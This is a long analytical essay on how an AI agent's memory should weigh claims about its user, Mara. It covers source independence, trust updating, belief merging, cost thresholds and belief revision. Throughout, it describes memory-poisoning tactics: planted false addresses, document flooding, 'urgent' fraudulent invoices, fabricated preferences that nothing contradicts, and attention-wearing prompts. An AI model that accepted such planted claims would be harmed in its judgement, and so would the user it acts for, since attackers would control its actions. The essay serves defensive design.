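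The calculation also assumes that the agent chose its documents before knowing what they said. If it searches Mara's files for "Lisbon", the results will all mention Lisbon and seem to agree, even if many other documents place her in Oslo. The agent also has to recognise its own notes, because a note it made from the doctor's letter isn't a second source for what the letter says. The reliability of a rule requiring two independent sources therefore depends on how well the agent knows where its documents came from.

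### Hearing it again from the same source

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, it can be better to hear a claim twice from one source than once each from two. Take the sender who has a one in ten chance of knowing Mara's city and otherwise names one of 100 at random. If this sender says Lisbon on two occasions, the ratio is about 1,100, compared with 147 for two different senders. Someone who was guessing would probably have named a different city the second time, so the repetition is strong evidence that the sender knows. Two sources are better only if

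(1 − r)(1 − a) < ½

This seems wrong for most documents, because people who are mistaken about Mara's address don't pick a new city each time they write. Claveau (2013) makes this kind of objection in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, where varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* adds that, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of consistent reports from one source never looks too good to be true. If a mistaken sender always repeats the same city, the second report adds nothing and the ratio stays at 12.

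Another of their results, more useful for agents, is that a source can make a hypothesis less credible by confirming too many things that would follow from it. Suppose the hypothesis is that Mara has moved from Oslo to Lisbon, and a people-search website confirms that she has a Lisbon library card and has let her Oslo flat. The site has a 50% chance of being accurate, and if it isn't, it confirms 90% of details whether or not they are true. Each detail has a 30% chance of being true if she has moved and a 2% chance if she hasn't. The first confirmation alone gives a likelihood ratio of 1.30 in favour of the move, but the two together give only 1.11, because the second mainly suggests that the site confirms everything.

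### Judging a source by what the agent already believes

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of revising trust in a source. An outcome-based strategy compares the source's reports with how things turned out, as an agent does when it logs which claims Mara later confirmed. A belief-based strategy compares them with what the agent currently believes. People do this all the time. If a stranger tells you the earth is flat, you will probably trust the stranger less on other matters. An agent may have little choice but to use the belief-based strategy, because it never learns the outcome of many claims.

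The paper examines a belief-based model by Olsson. Let P be the agent's probability for a claim, and let t be its trust in the source, meaning the expected chance that the source is right. After the source states the claim,

new P = tP / [tP + (1 − t)(1 − P)]

For each accuracy x the source might have, the agent also multiplies the weight it gives x by xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), where P is the probability it gave the claim before seeing the report, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The agent therefore trusts the source more when it reports something the agent already thought likely, and less when it reports something the agent thought unlikely.

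Suppose that Mara really has moved to Lisbon, but her agent is 95% sure that she still lives in Oslo. Her sister mentions the move in four emails. The agent starts with an average trust of 0.67 in the sister, spread over possible accuracies as in the paper's simulations (a Beta(2,1) distribution). Working through the two rules gives these results:

| Emails so far | Probability that Mara has moved | Trust in her sister |
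|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 8.1% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.31 |

After four true emails from the sister, the agent is slightly surer of its false belief about Oslo than it was before the first. Because her emails contradict that belief, by the third the agent thinks she is wrong more often than right, so it counts what she says as evidence for the opposite.

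Much of the error comes from a shortcut in the model, which stores belief and trust separately and so does not record that the sister looked unreliable only because the agent assumed Mara was in Oslo. If the agent weighed all four emails together under each possible level of accuracy, the probability of the move would rise to about 21%. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that the model's agents are naive, and treat the model as a rule of thumb to test by simulation.

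In the researchers' earlier simulations, isolated agents who revised their trust did about as well as agents who never did, and sometimes worse. In the newer simulations, agents in groups of 50 received evidence that was right 66% of the time and could also share their beliefs with each other. The agents who revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the groups that revised their trust split into lasting camps, in which evidence against a camp's view could count in its favour.

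If an agent trusts sources that agree with what it already believes, an attacker could get a false address into its memory early, and the agent would then lose trust in everyone who reports the right one. A more patient attacker could gain trust by sending accurate messages that repeat what the agent already believes, such as that Mara lives in Oslo.

An agent still has to consider the source of a claim. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that a reader who can't check a claim directly would be wrong to ignore the source's expertise, its motives and whether it would be expected to make that claim. But the agent should draw its evidence about a source from its log of outcomes, not from the belief in dispute. Until an outcome settles the matter, the agent can record that the sister and the stored note disagree without lowering its trust in either.

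### Combining sources by counting or by distance

Belief merging uses a fixed rule to combine what several sources say. In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007) asked when a source can get a result it prefers by lying. A rule is strategy-proof if no source can gain by lying, even when it knows what every other source will say.

The main example applies the rule to the wishes of three friends planning a holiday, but the rule works the same way for beliefs. The friends must decide whether to go for a long time, whether to go to the seaside, and whether to go to the mountains. Each friend lists the combinations of yes-or-no answers they would accept. The distance from a combination to a friend's list is the smallest number of answers that must change to match a combination on the list. The rule adds up the three distances and picks the combinations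 with the lowest total. One friend, Marie, would accept a short holiday at home, a short one in the mountains, or a long one that includes both seaside and mountains. The table shows what happens if she leaves the long holiday off her list. The four combinations it omits all have totals of 3 or more.

| Holiday | Marie (honest) | Alain | Pierre | Total | Marie (lying) | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
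| Short, at home | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Long, seaside only | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| Long, seaside and mountains | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When Marie is honest, three holidays tie, including a long seaside holiday she doesn't want. The seaside holiday looks nearly acceptable to her because it is only one answer away from the long holiday on her list. She removes it from the result by hiding that she would enjoy a long holiday with both.

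Everaere and colleagues measured a liar's success in three ways: whether the result is compatible with the liar's true view, whether it implies that view, and what share of the possibilities it leaves open fits that view.

| Rule | When no lie can succeed |
|---|---|
| Count how many sources accept each possibility | Always, on all three measures |
| Add up distances, as in the example | On all three measures, if the liar's true view allows exactly one possibility; on the first two, also if there are only two sources and no outside constraint on the result |
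| Compare the largest distances first, to avoid leaving any source far from the result | Only on the second measure, and only with two sources, no outside constraint and a true view that allows exactly one possibility |

They also found that no rule of this general type rewards a source for pretending to believe less than it does. Marie's lie worked because she pretended to be more definite than she was. A fourth measure is how close the result comes to the liar's view, even if the two are incompatible. On that measure, none of the rules they examined was strategy-proof.

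Counting supporters defeats Marie's lie, because each of the three leading holidays has two supporters whether or not she tells the truth. But suppose she is honest and hands in her list twice. The two short holidays now have three supporters each and the seaside trip still has two, so she gets the same result as she did by lying under the other rule.

Someone who wants to mislead Mara's agent can write as many documents as they like. The theorems don't cover this because they compare an honest source with a lying one while keeping the number of sources fixed. Flooding the agent with documents is guaranteed to work if it uses a majority rule, which Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, define partly by the requirement that any view will prevail if enough sources repeat it. That requirement may be fair to a group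 of voters, but it is a serious weakness in an agent that reads the web.

Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness* (2006), obtain stronger results by requiring each source to rate how implausible each possibility is on a shared scale, with 0 as the most plausible. Under their "max" rule, each possibility receives the highest rating that any source gives it. No single source can then bring the result closer to its own view by lying or staying silent. On the strictest of their measures of closeness, no group of sources can either. But a document rarely comes with ratings, so the agent would have to supply them, on a scale that means the same thing for every source.

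Their tests replace or remove sources but never add copies. Exact copies make no difference under the max rule, since repeating a rating can't change which one is worst. But a single extreme document can change the result. Suppose three honest sources rate Oslo 0 and Lisbon 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is more plausible, and one hostile document rates Oslo 3 and Lisbon 0. The merged ratings are 3 for Oslo and 2 for Lisbon, so Lisbon wins. If the agent added the ratings instead, the totals would be 3 for Oslo and 6 for Lisbon, and Oslo would win. With three copies of the hostile document, however, the totals would be 9 and 6, and Lisbon would win.

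If we treat the view an attacker wants to impose as its goal, a strategy-proof rule guarantees that the attacker can do no better than to state that view openly, but the attempt may still succeed. An agent therefore has to limit how much influence one person can have, by counting origins instead of documents. It could give all anonymous web pages a single vote between them, because one person might have written them all, and give separate votes only to sources that an attacker can't easily create in large numbers, such as a clinic's verified account.

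### Asking Mara

Mara is the source an attacker will find hardest to duplicate. If she confirms that she has moved, that is excellent corroboration, because she knows where she lives without the document. Her answer can do more than corroborate claim C, that she wants one supplier's invoices paid without being asked, because if the claim was false and she now agrees to the arrangement, it becomes true.

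Her word is less independent on claim A, since she may believe that she is allergic to penicillin only because the doctor who wrote the letter told her. By confirming the letter, she can rule out that it belongs to another patient, but not that the doctor misdiagnosed her.

How the agent asks also affects how much her answer is worth. Suppose it shows her the message "You have moved to Lisbon. Update your address?" with a button for yes. If she reads the question, she answers correctly, and if she doesn't, she presses yes. When c is the chance that she reads it, her yes has a likelihood ratio of

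1 / (1 − c)

An agent can ask its user whether what a document says about her is true, but she may say yes without reading the question. If she always answers correctly when she reads the question and always says yes when she doesn't, how much her yes counts as confirmation depends on how often she reads. If she reads 99% of such questions, she is 100 times as likely to say yes when the document is right as when it is wrong. The ratio falls to 10 if she reads 90% and to 2 if she reads half. A yes given without reading adds no more evidence than another copy of the document would.

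Forty questions a day at 15 seconds each would take Mara ten minutes a day, or about 60 hours a year. The questions would also become less useful, because people who see the same kind of prompt forty times a day stop reading it. An attacker could send harmless claims to wear down her attention before sending a harmful one.

Open questions avoid some of this, because Mara can't answer "Where do you live now?" with "Lisbon" by pressing a button without thinking. The agent should also ask through a channel that outsiders can't write to, since anyone who controls her email could answer an emailed question for her. Most questions can wait until the answer matters, such as when she next wants a flight home. She will have the answer ready then, and the agent won't have to ask about claims that never come up.

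## How much evidence does a claim need when more is at stake?

It seems reasonable to trust someone by default when you ask for the time, but reckless when you are choosing an operation. Bräuer's *Looking beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism* builds a theory on this contrast. Bob asks a pedestrian for the time so he won't be late for a beer with friends, and he may believe her unless something seems wrong. Nadja, a heart surgeon with time to weigh her options, asks a colleague which procedure is most promising. She has no reason to distrust him, but this alone would be a poor defence at a malpractice trial if the operation failed.

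Bräuer explains the difference by a norm that speakers should assert something only when they are in a good enough position to do so. Speakers rarely know what hearers will do with the information, so the standard has to suit many purposes and is fairly high. It can't be extremely high, or people would seldom dare to tell each other anything. A hearer may therefore presume that a speaker has met the ordinary standard, but can't presume that this standard is high enough for an unusually risky decision. For such a decision, the hearer no longer has a presumptive right to believe the speaker and needs a further reason, such as knowing that the speaker is an expert or understands how much depends on the answer.

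An agent usually can't tell a document's author what depends on the document being right. Some authors already know. A doctor who writes an allergy letter, for example, knows that someone may prescribe drugs based on it. But a conference organiser who lists Mara as living in Lisbon doesn't know that an agent might use the entry to change her address at the bank. If Bräuer is right, the agent may presume that the organiser took ordinary care, but that isn't enough to justify changing the address.

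### Does risk affect belief or only action?

One could object that Nadja may believe her colleague but may not act on that belief. Bräuer replies that we defend our actions partly by defending the beliefs behind them, so the two are hard to separate.

This disagreement is part of a wider dispute. *Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that practical matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong, help determine whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. *Purism* is the view that only matters related to truth, such as evidence and reliability, do so. Gao describes the standard example in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*. Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and must decide whether to queue on Friday or come back the next morning. If little depends on paying in her cheque, she seems to know that the bank will be open, but if a great deal depends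 on it, she seems not to know, even though her evidence is the same.

Fantl and McGrath base their argument for encroachment on the idea that if you know something, you may act on it. People can know things that have a small chance of being false, but when enough is at stake, it would be wrong to act on them. They conclude that raising the stakes can make someone stop knowing something. Boyd (2016), in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, responds that a major argument for encroachment confuses whether people know something with whether they are acting responsibly.

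Whoever is right about knowledge, an agent should not let the stakes change its probabilities. Gao notes that someone whose degrees of belief shift with the stakes, without new evidence, may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent that did this would also risk counting the stakes twice. Suppose it lowers the probability that Mara wants a supplier's invoices paid because money is at risk, and then demands a higher probability for the same reason. It will refuse payments that its evidence supports, and it will start a later task with nothing at risk from a probability that is too low.

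Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. This lets the stakes affect whether to accept a claim without changing how probable it is. L. Jonathan Cohen holds that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't accept this until she has checked, because so much depends on it. People can also accept a claim they don't believe, as when a scientist works from a theory without thinking it literally true.

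Nadja can likewise believe her colleague without yet accepting his answer as a basis for surgery. This distinction preserves both intuitions and is easy to build into an agent. So far, this report has treated belief as storing a claim and later relying on it, which doesn't separate belief from acceptance. An agent can separate them by keeping an estimate of how probable a claim is and deciding for each task whether it is probable enough to rely on.

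### A threshold for relying on a claim

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let c₁ be the cost of relying on it when it is false and c₂ the cost of ignoring it when it is true, and suppose that the right decision costs nothing. Relying on the claim then has an average cost of (1 − p)c₁, and ignoring it has an average cost of pc₂. Relying is cheaper when

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

As *UtilityBench* (2026) describes it, cost-sensitive learning also minimises the expected cost of mistakes. According to Gao, the philosopher Mark Schroeder likewise counts the cost of believing something false and the cost of missing a truth among the reasons that bear on whether to believe or withhold judgement.

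The next table applies the formula to two claims about Mara, with illustrative costs.

| | Claim C: pay one supplier without asking | Claim A: allergic to penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of relying on it if false (c₁) | 200 (the money goes to a fraudster) | 1 (she gets a second-choice antibiotic) |
| Cost of ignoring it if true (c₂) | 1 (an invoice waits for her approval) | 50 (she gets a drug she is allergic to) |
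| Threshold | 200/201 ≈ 0.995 | 1/51 ≈ 0.02 |

Hardly any document could meet the threshold for the payment. Suppose one user in twenty would have given such an instruction, so the odds start at 1 to 19. To reach the required odds of 200 to 1, the agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3,800. Even if honest documents were never wrong, attackers would have to control fewer than one such document in 3,800, and designers could hardly confirm a rate that low by sampling.

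For the allergy, the threshold is below 0.10, the probability the agent gave the claim before reading anything. The agent should therefore take precautions even if no document mentions penicillin. Like the scientist, it would then be acting on a claim that it thinks is probably false. The unrelated web page raises the probability to 0.18 and the doctor's letter raises it to 0.94, but the precaution is justified without either.

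High stakes can thus lower the threshold as well as raise it. If the allergic reaction were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to 0.002. If both outcomes were ten times as bad, the threshold would not change, because it depends only on the ratio between them. Nadja and Hannah both stand to lose a lot if they rely on something false, which is why their cases make it look as if high stakes always call for more evidence.

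The overall size of the costs matters for a different decision, which is whether to ask. Let k be the cost of asking, and suppose the answer is always right. Asking is cheaper than both relying and ignoring when

k/c₂ < p < 1 − k/c₁

If k is 0.02, the agent should ask about the allergy whenever its probability is between 0.0004 and 0.98. That range includes 0.10, 0.18 and 0.94, and even the 0.01 that remains if a doctor's letter about her allergies doesn't mention penicillin. So the agent should ask before any medical step, whatever the document says. It may need to ask the clinic, since Mara could be repeating a doctor's mistake. For the payment, the range is 0.02 to 0.9999. The range widens when both possible mistakes become more harmful, so asking is worthwhile in more cases.

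This fits another of Bräuer's examples. Two travellers have an important meeting at Chicago airport, and a stranger tells them that their flight stops there. They check with an airport agent, which takes a minute. When there is no quick way to check, it may be reasonable to decide on the evidence at hand. Bräuer allows an emergency surgeon to act on any scrap of information. Gao gives the example of someone who can confirm a party only by phoning a friend who will talk for an hour.

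The formula gives a reliable threshold only if the costs put into it are reliable. Suppose the supplier's email warns of a late fee of 500. If the agent uses that figure for c₂, the threshold for paying falls from 0.995 to 200/700, or about 0.29. Gao observes that time pressure tends to lower the bar for belief, and a fraudster who writes "urgent" is exploiting that. The agent must therefore get the costs from Mara or the designers, never from the document that makes the claim.

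Attackers can exploit a low threshold too. Avoiding one antibiotic does Mara little harm, but an attacker who planted a dozen false allergies could leave her without a good treatment. The agent has to consider the combined harm of such precautions.

Stating the consequences of a mistake in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model apply the rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that the leading models it tested were "effectively penalty-blind" when prompts stated a penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models answered difficult questions even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that models chose better when they estimated their confidence and weighed the penalties in separate steps. Applying the threshold to their stated confidence afterwards also improved the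 outcome. These experiments used test questions rather than claims about users, but they suggest that ordinary code should compare the model's confidence with the threshold.

### Checking when the agent writes or when it acts

An agent could demand evidence for a claim before storing it or when about to use it. If the agent checks only before storing the claim, it has to apply one standard of evidence to every later use, even though the stakes may differ greatly between uses. The next table gives illustrative stakes for claim B, that Mara has moved to Lisbon.

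| Use of the claim | Cost if false (c₁) | Cost of ignoring it if true (c₂) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show her the weather in Lisbon | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Send a parcel there | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Change her address at the bank | 500 | 5 | 0.99 |

If a claim about the user has a 0.85 probability of being true, the agent can use it for a weather or parcel task but not for a banking task. If the agent saved only claims with a probability of at least 0.99, it would lose this useful one. A threshold of 0.50 would keep the claim, but the agent would then need a second check to avoid using it for banking.

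Checks made when a note is written have the best evidence, because the whole document is still available, but they still miss a lot. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) had three open models judge 391 notes that memory systems had made from conversations. The conversations didn't support 78 of the notes. One said that a woman was building a sports academy, when she had only said that she hoped to. The models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method.

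A stricter check can reject true information. Liu and Zhao asked three models to verify four extra details, all true, before admitting valid notes. One model's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and another's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while the third's hardly changed. A check that looks for signs of attack can also miss a plain falsehood. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a poisoned memory that passes screening because it contains nothing suspicious.

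When an agent uses a stored note, it knows what it is about to do and can decide how much evidence to require, but it may have lost the evidence by then. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) compared checks at writing and at reading on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. The check run when notes were written saw each whole message and its speaker, and it blocked 0.4% of messages. The check run when notes were read saw only the extracted note, without its source or the question it was meant to help answer. It rejected notes 2.2% of the time and withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 rejections, the content of the note justified only two.

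Accuracy didn't fall detectably, partly because many of the rejected notes were irrelevant to the question. The two checks also used different prompts, so their timing may not explain the whole difference. Bhowmik suggests giving the later check both the question and the original message, but didn't test this.

Checking a belief when the agent uses it can also miss some errors, because some beliefs never lead to a distinct action. A false note about Mara's favourite brand may skew a hundred recommendations, none of which seems important enough to check. By the time a serious decision comes up, the agent may also have written other notes that rely on the false one.

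The two checks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. When saving a claim to memory, the agent can keep one it doesn't yet believe if it also records the source. When it later uses the claim, it can judge whether that source is reliable enough for what is at stake in the task. *MemLineage* (2026) takes a related approach, leaving memories available but checking where they came from before a sensitive action.

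### Can a false belief wrong the person it is about?

So far, the harm from a false belief has come from acting on it. Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue in *Doxastic Wronging* that a belief can itself wrong someone. In their example, someone with a long history of alcohol problems has been sober for eight months. A guest at a reception spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home, his spouse smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. Basu and Schroeder think he would want an apology for the belief. An apology for not investigating, or for letting her suspicion show, would seem hollow if she went on believing it.

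The usual reply is that only evidence should govern belief, so if the spouse has good enough evidence, she has nothing to apologise for. Basu and Schroeder answer that the moral stakes affect how much evidence is enough, so a belief that wrongs someone is never epistemically justified. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, separates the idea that morality can raise the standard of evidence from the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, since the first could be true without the second.

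In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre consider a case where the spouse doesn't come to believe that he is drinking, but her confidence that he is rises from 10% to 80%. This would hurt him almost as much as believing it, yet it is hard to see why moral considerations should stop anyone from adjusting a probability to relevant evidence. They argue that any wrong lies in something related to the belief, such as not hearing his explanation, not looking for more evidence, or how she treats him.

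Their account is enough for designing an agent, and it doesn't require deciding whether software can wrong anyone. Designers control what an agent infers, whether it asks first and what it stores. If Mara's agent finds a wine merchant's receipt and stores "Mara is drinking again", she has a complaint against the people who built it to do so, whatever we think about the belief. Adding "probably" to the note wouldn't help much, because finding either version in her memory file could hurt her, even if the agent never used it. Since storing a claim like this can do harm by itself, checking it only when the agent uses it is too late.

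The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". A person can demand a correction and make the organisation restrict its use of a disputed entry while checking it. If she didn't supply the data herself, she can also ask for any available information about where it came from. Like the threshold, the legal standard depends on what the record is for, but it doesn't specify a probability or require proof before an entry is recorded. A company whose agent discards the sources of its notes would struggle to check a disputed entry, or to tell Mara who said she had moved to Lisbon.

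## Does the theory of belief revision require accepting the newest claim?

Beliefs about a person often depend on each other. If Mara has moved from Oslo to Lisbon, her time zone has changed, she can't use her old plumber, and a note about her Oslo gym is probably out of date. An agent that comes to believe she has moved must decide which other beliefs to change. Belief revision, the formal theory of such changes, sets conditions that any sensible change should meet. One of these conditions seems to require the agent to accept the newest claim, whoever wrote it.

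The standard theory of belief revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to computer scientists' need for procedures to update databases and philosophers' search for standards of rational belief change. Alchourrón and Makinson had also worked on changes in legal codes, where a new law can conflict with old ones.

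### Belief sets and how they change

The model represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. If Mara's agent believes that she lives in Oslo and that she has only one home, K also contains "Mara doesn't live in Lisbon", even if that isn't written in any note. No real agent works out every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what the agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes.

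Write Cn(X) for everything that follows from the sentences in X, and ¬p for "p is false". An agent can change K in three ways:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the beliefs consistent.

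Expansion is too crude when p conflicts with K, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. An agent that simply added "Mara lives in Lisbon" to its beliefs about Oslo would be committed to every sentence there is, including that she is allergic to penicillin and that she isn't. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first stops believing that p is false, and then adds p. Six basic postulates say what the result should look like. (Here ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "contains nothing that isn't also in".)

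| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | After revising by p, the agent believes p |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what p and its old beliefs imply together |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the agent didn't believe that p was false, it adds p and gives up nothing |
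| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Revision leaves no contradiction unless p is itself contradictory |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Only the content of the new sentence matters, not its wording |

### Reading that Mara has moved

Suppose the agent reads claim B, that Mara has moved to Lisbon, and revises by "Mara lives in Lisbon". Its belief set K already contains "Mara does not live in Lisbon", which follows from "Mara lives in Oslo" and "Mara has only one home". The agent has to give up at least one of those two beliefs before it can add the new one. The postulates don't determine which. The choice depends on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory offers little guidance on where to get such a ranking.

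Whichever belief the agent gives up, Success guarantees that it ends up believing that Mara is in Lisbon. The operation ∗ takes only the old beliefs and the new sentence as inputs, so it can't account for the source. A letter from Mara's sister and an anonymous web page lead to the same result. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, also complain of an "overwhelming bias" towards the most recent observation. If nine messages place Mara in Oslo and a tenth places her in Lisbon, the agent believes the tenth, even if an attacker wrote it.

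Many memory systems for agents also favour the latest entry. According to *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), a system called Mem0 lets a model update or delete existing notes, while another, Zep, keeps an outdated note but marks it as no longer valid. *MoM* (2026) objects that a system that overwrites its notes can't recover from a wrong entry, and that systems like Zep, although they keep the old one, still settle conflicts by timestamp. *FadeMem* (2026) has a gradual version of the same rule. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the old one keeps only part of its strength:

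new strength = old strength × exp(−ρa)

Here ρ is a constant and a is the age gap between the two memories, measured as a fraction of a fixed period and capped at 1. A months-old belief can therefore lose more strength than one from yesterday, and the formula does not depend on who made the new claim.

Overwriting does well on tests in which the latest statement is true. *TEPA* (2026) reports one such test, in which a system that kept only the latest value answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for a system that kept adding notes. *TEPA* describes the test's updates as clean, with the system observing the latest fact directly. The result is a good reason to replace outdated notes, but the test contains no false updates, so it can't show how much harm overwriting does when someone plants one.

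Even without an attacker, the newest statement is not always the one to keep. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a new state replacing an old one, a user correcting a mistake, and two states that hold in different contexts. In the last case, for example, Mara might spend her working week in Lisbon and her weekends in Oslo. The statement the agent read most recently may also come from an old document. If the agent opens a tenancy agreement from 2019 and treats the address as current, it will wrongly conclude that Mara lives in a flat she left years ago.

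Claim B raises another complication because it reports a change in the world. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, distinguish revision, in which an agent learns more about a fixed situation, from *update*, in which it learns that the situation has changed. If the agent treats claim B as a revision, the Oslo note was a mistake, but if it treats the claim as an update, the note was right until Mara moved. Friedman and Halpern show that much of the difference disappears if the agent dates its beliefs. "Mara lived in Oslo in March" doesn't contradict "Mara lives in Lisbon in June", so the agent can believe both.

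Dating the notes is good practice, but it makes a false claim easier to add. If the agent's beliefs cover only March, none of them conflicts with a claim about June.

### Claims that nothing contradicts

Before it reads any documents, Mara's agent has no belief either way about claim A, that she is allergic to penicillin. Since K doesn't contain "Mara is not allergic to penicillin", Vacuity applies, and revising by the claim is the same as expanding by it, so the agent adds the allergy and gives up nothing. The agent adds claim C, that she wants one supplier's invoices paid without being asked, in the same way if it has no belief about how she wants them handled.

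According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, and logicians have designed operators that can reject an input. But dropping Success alone wouldn't help with claims A and C, because Vacuity also entails that the agent believes p after revising by it, as long as the agent didn't already believe the opposite. If the agent can reject only claims that contradict its existing beliefs, it will protect Mara's address but still accept anyone's claims about subjects she has never mentioned.

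An attacker can choose those subjects. Dash and colleagues describe attacks that present a fabricated preference or requirement as ordinary information, without any instruction to remember it, in a form that fits the agent's policy on what to keep. Contradiction checks will miss such a claim if memory holds nothing on the subject. *Memanto* (2026), for example, describes a memory system that stops when a new note contradicts an old one and asks the agent whether to replace the old note, keep it, or store both with a flag. That is a sensible way to handle the move to Lisbon, but the claim about invoices would not trigger it because there is no old note to contradict.

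Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how false claims in a shared memory affect later answers. Teams of six agents wrote to the memory in invented scenarios, and a separate model then answered questions using only that memory. In 553 tests, the memory held one relevant false belief and no competing true one. The four models tested asserted the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time. In another 160 tests, the memory held both a true belief and a false one. The models then gave only the false answer 15% of the time, and gave both answers in another 46 tests.

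The models had no other sources to check, so an agent with access to Mara's files might do better. The tests with a competing truth also all used one kind of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the right answer. Still, a contradiction at least gave the models a sign that a claim might be false. The study also tested a published defence that checks whether a new claim is consistent with its cited sources and with related memories. Depending on the model, this check rejected only 0% to 18% of the false claims, because the cited documents did support them.

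Filling the gaps in the agent's beliefs with negative ones, such as "Mara has no allergies that she hasn't mentioned", would not be enough for it to reject the claim about penicillin. The claim would contradict that belief, but Success would still require the agent to accept it. The agent also needs a rule that lets it keep its prior view.

### Revising by what the document says

So far, the agent has revised its beliefs by whatever sentence it read. The six postulates don't require this, because they describe only what follows once an agent revises by p, not when it should do so.

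Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that we can't judge a postulate such as Success without first saying what the new information is supposed to be. Gärdenfors took it to be something the agent has already accepted as true, which makes Success almost true by definition. But an agent can observe something without yet accepting what it suggests. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. The observation conflicts with her theory, but she probably won't abandon the theory after one trial.

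Friedman and Halpern describe two consistent ways to set up the theory. In the first, the agent's observations are certain and never false. In the second, the agent weighs an observation against what it already believes, and may reject it. They point out that even the first can handle an unreliable sensor, because the agent can be certain of what the sensor reads without being certain that the reading matches the state of the world.

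An agent that reads documents should likewise revise by "document D says p" instead of by p. Success then requires only that the agent believe D says p, which is harmless because D does say it. The order in which documents arrive also stops mattering, so the last one gets no special weight. When observations are certain, making them one at a time leads to the same beliefs as making them all at once.

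Claim C shows what happens to Vacuity. Let c be "Mara wants this supplier's invoices paid without being asked", and let e be "an email from the supplier's address says c". Suppose the agent had no belief about c and didn't expect the email to say anything else. By Vacuity,

K ∗ e = K + e = Cn(K ∪ {e})

The agent now believes e. Whether it also believes c depends on a rule of ordinary logic, by which c follows from K together with e exactly when "if e, then c" follows from K alone:

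c ∈ K ∗ e if and only if (e → c) ∈ K

The agent does not come to believe that Mara wants the invoices paid unless it already believed that the supplier's email would be right about this. It has little reason to believe that, since the supplier gains from the arrangement. The agent stores the fact that the supplier wrote this, and the next invoice waits for Mara's approval. If she then types "yes, just pay them", the agent revises its beliefs to include the fact that Mara said she wants the invoices paid. Because it already believes that she is right about what she wants, it concludes that she wants them paid.

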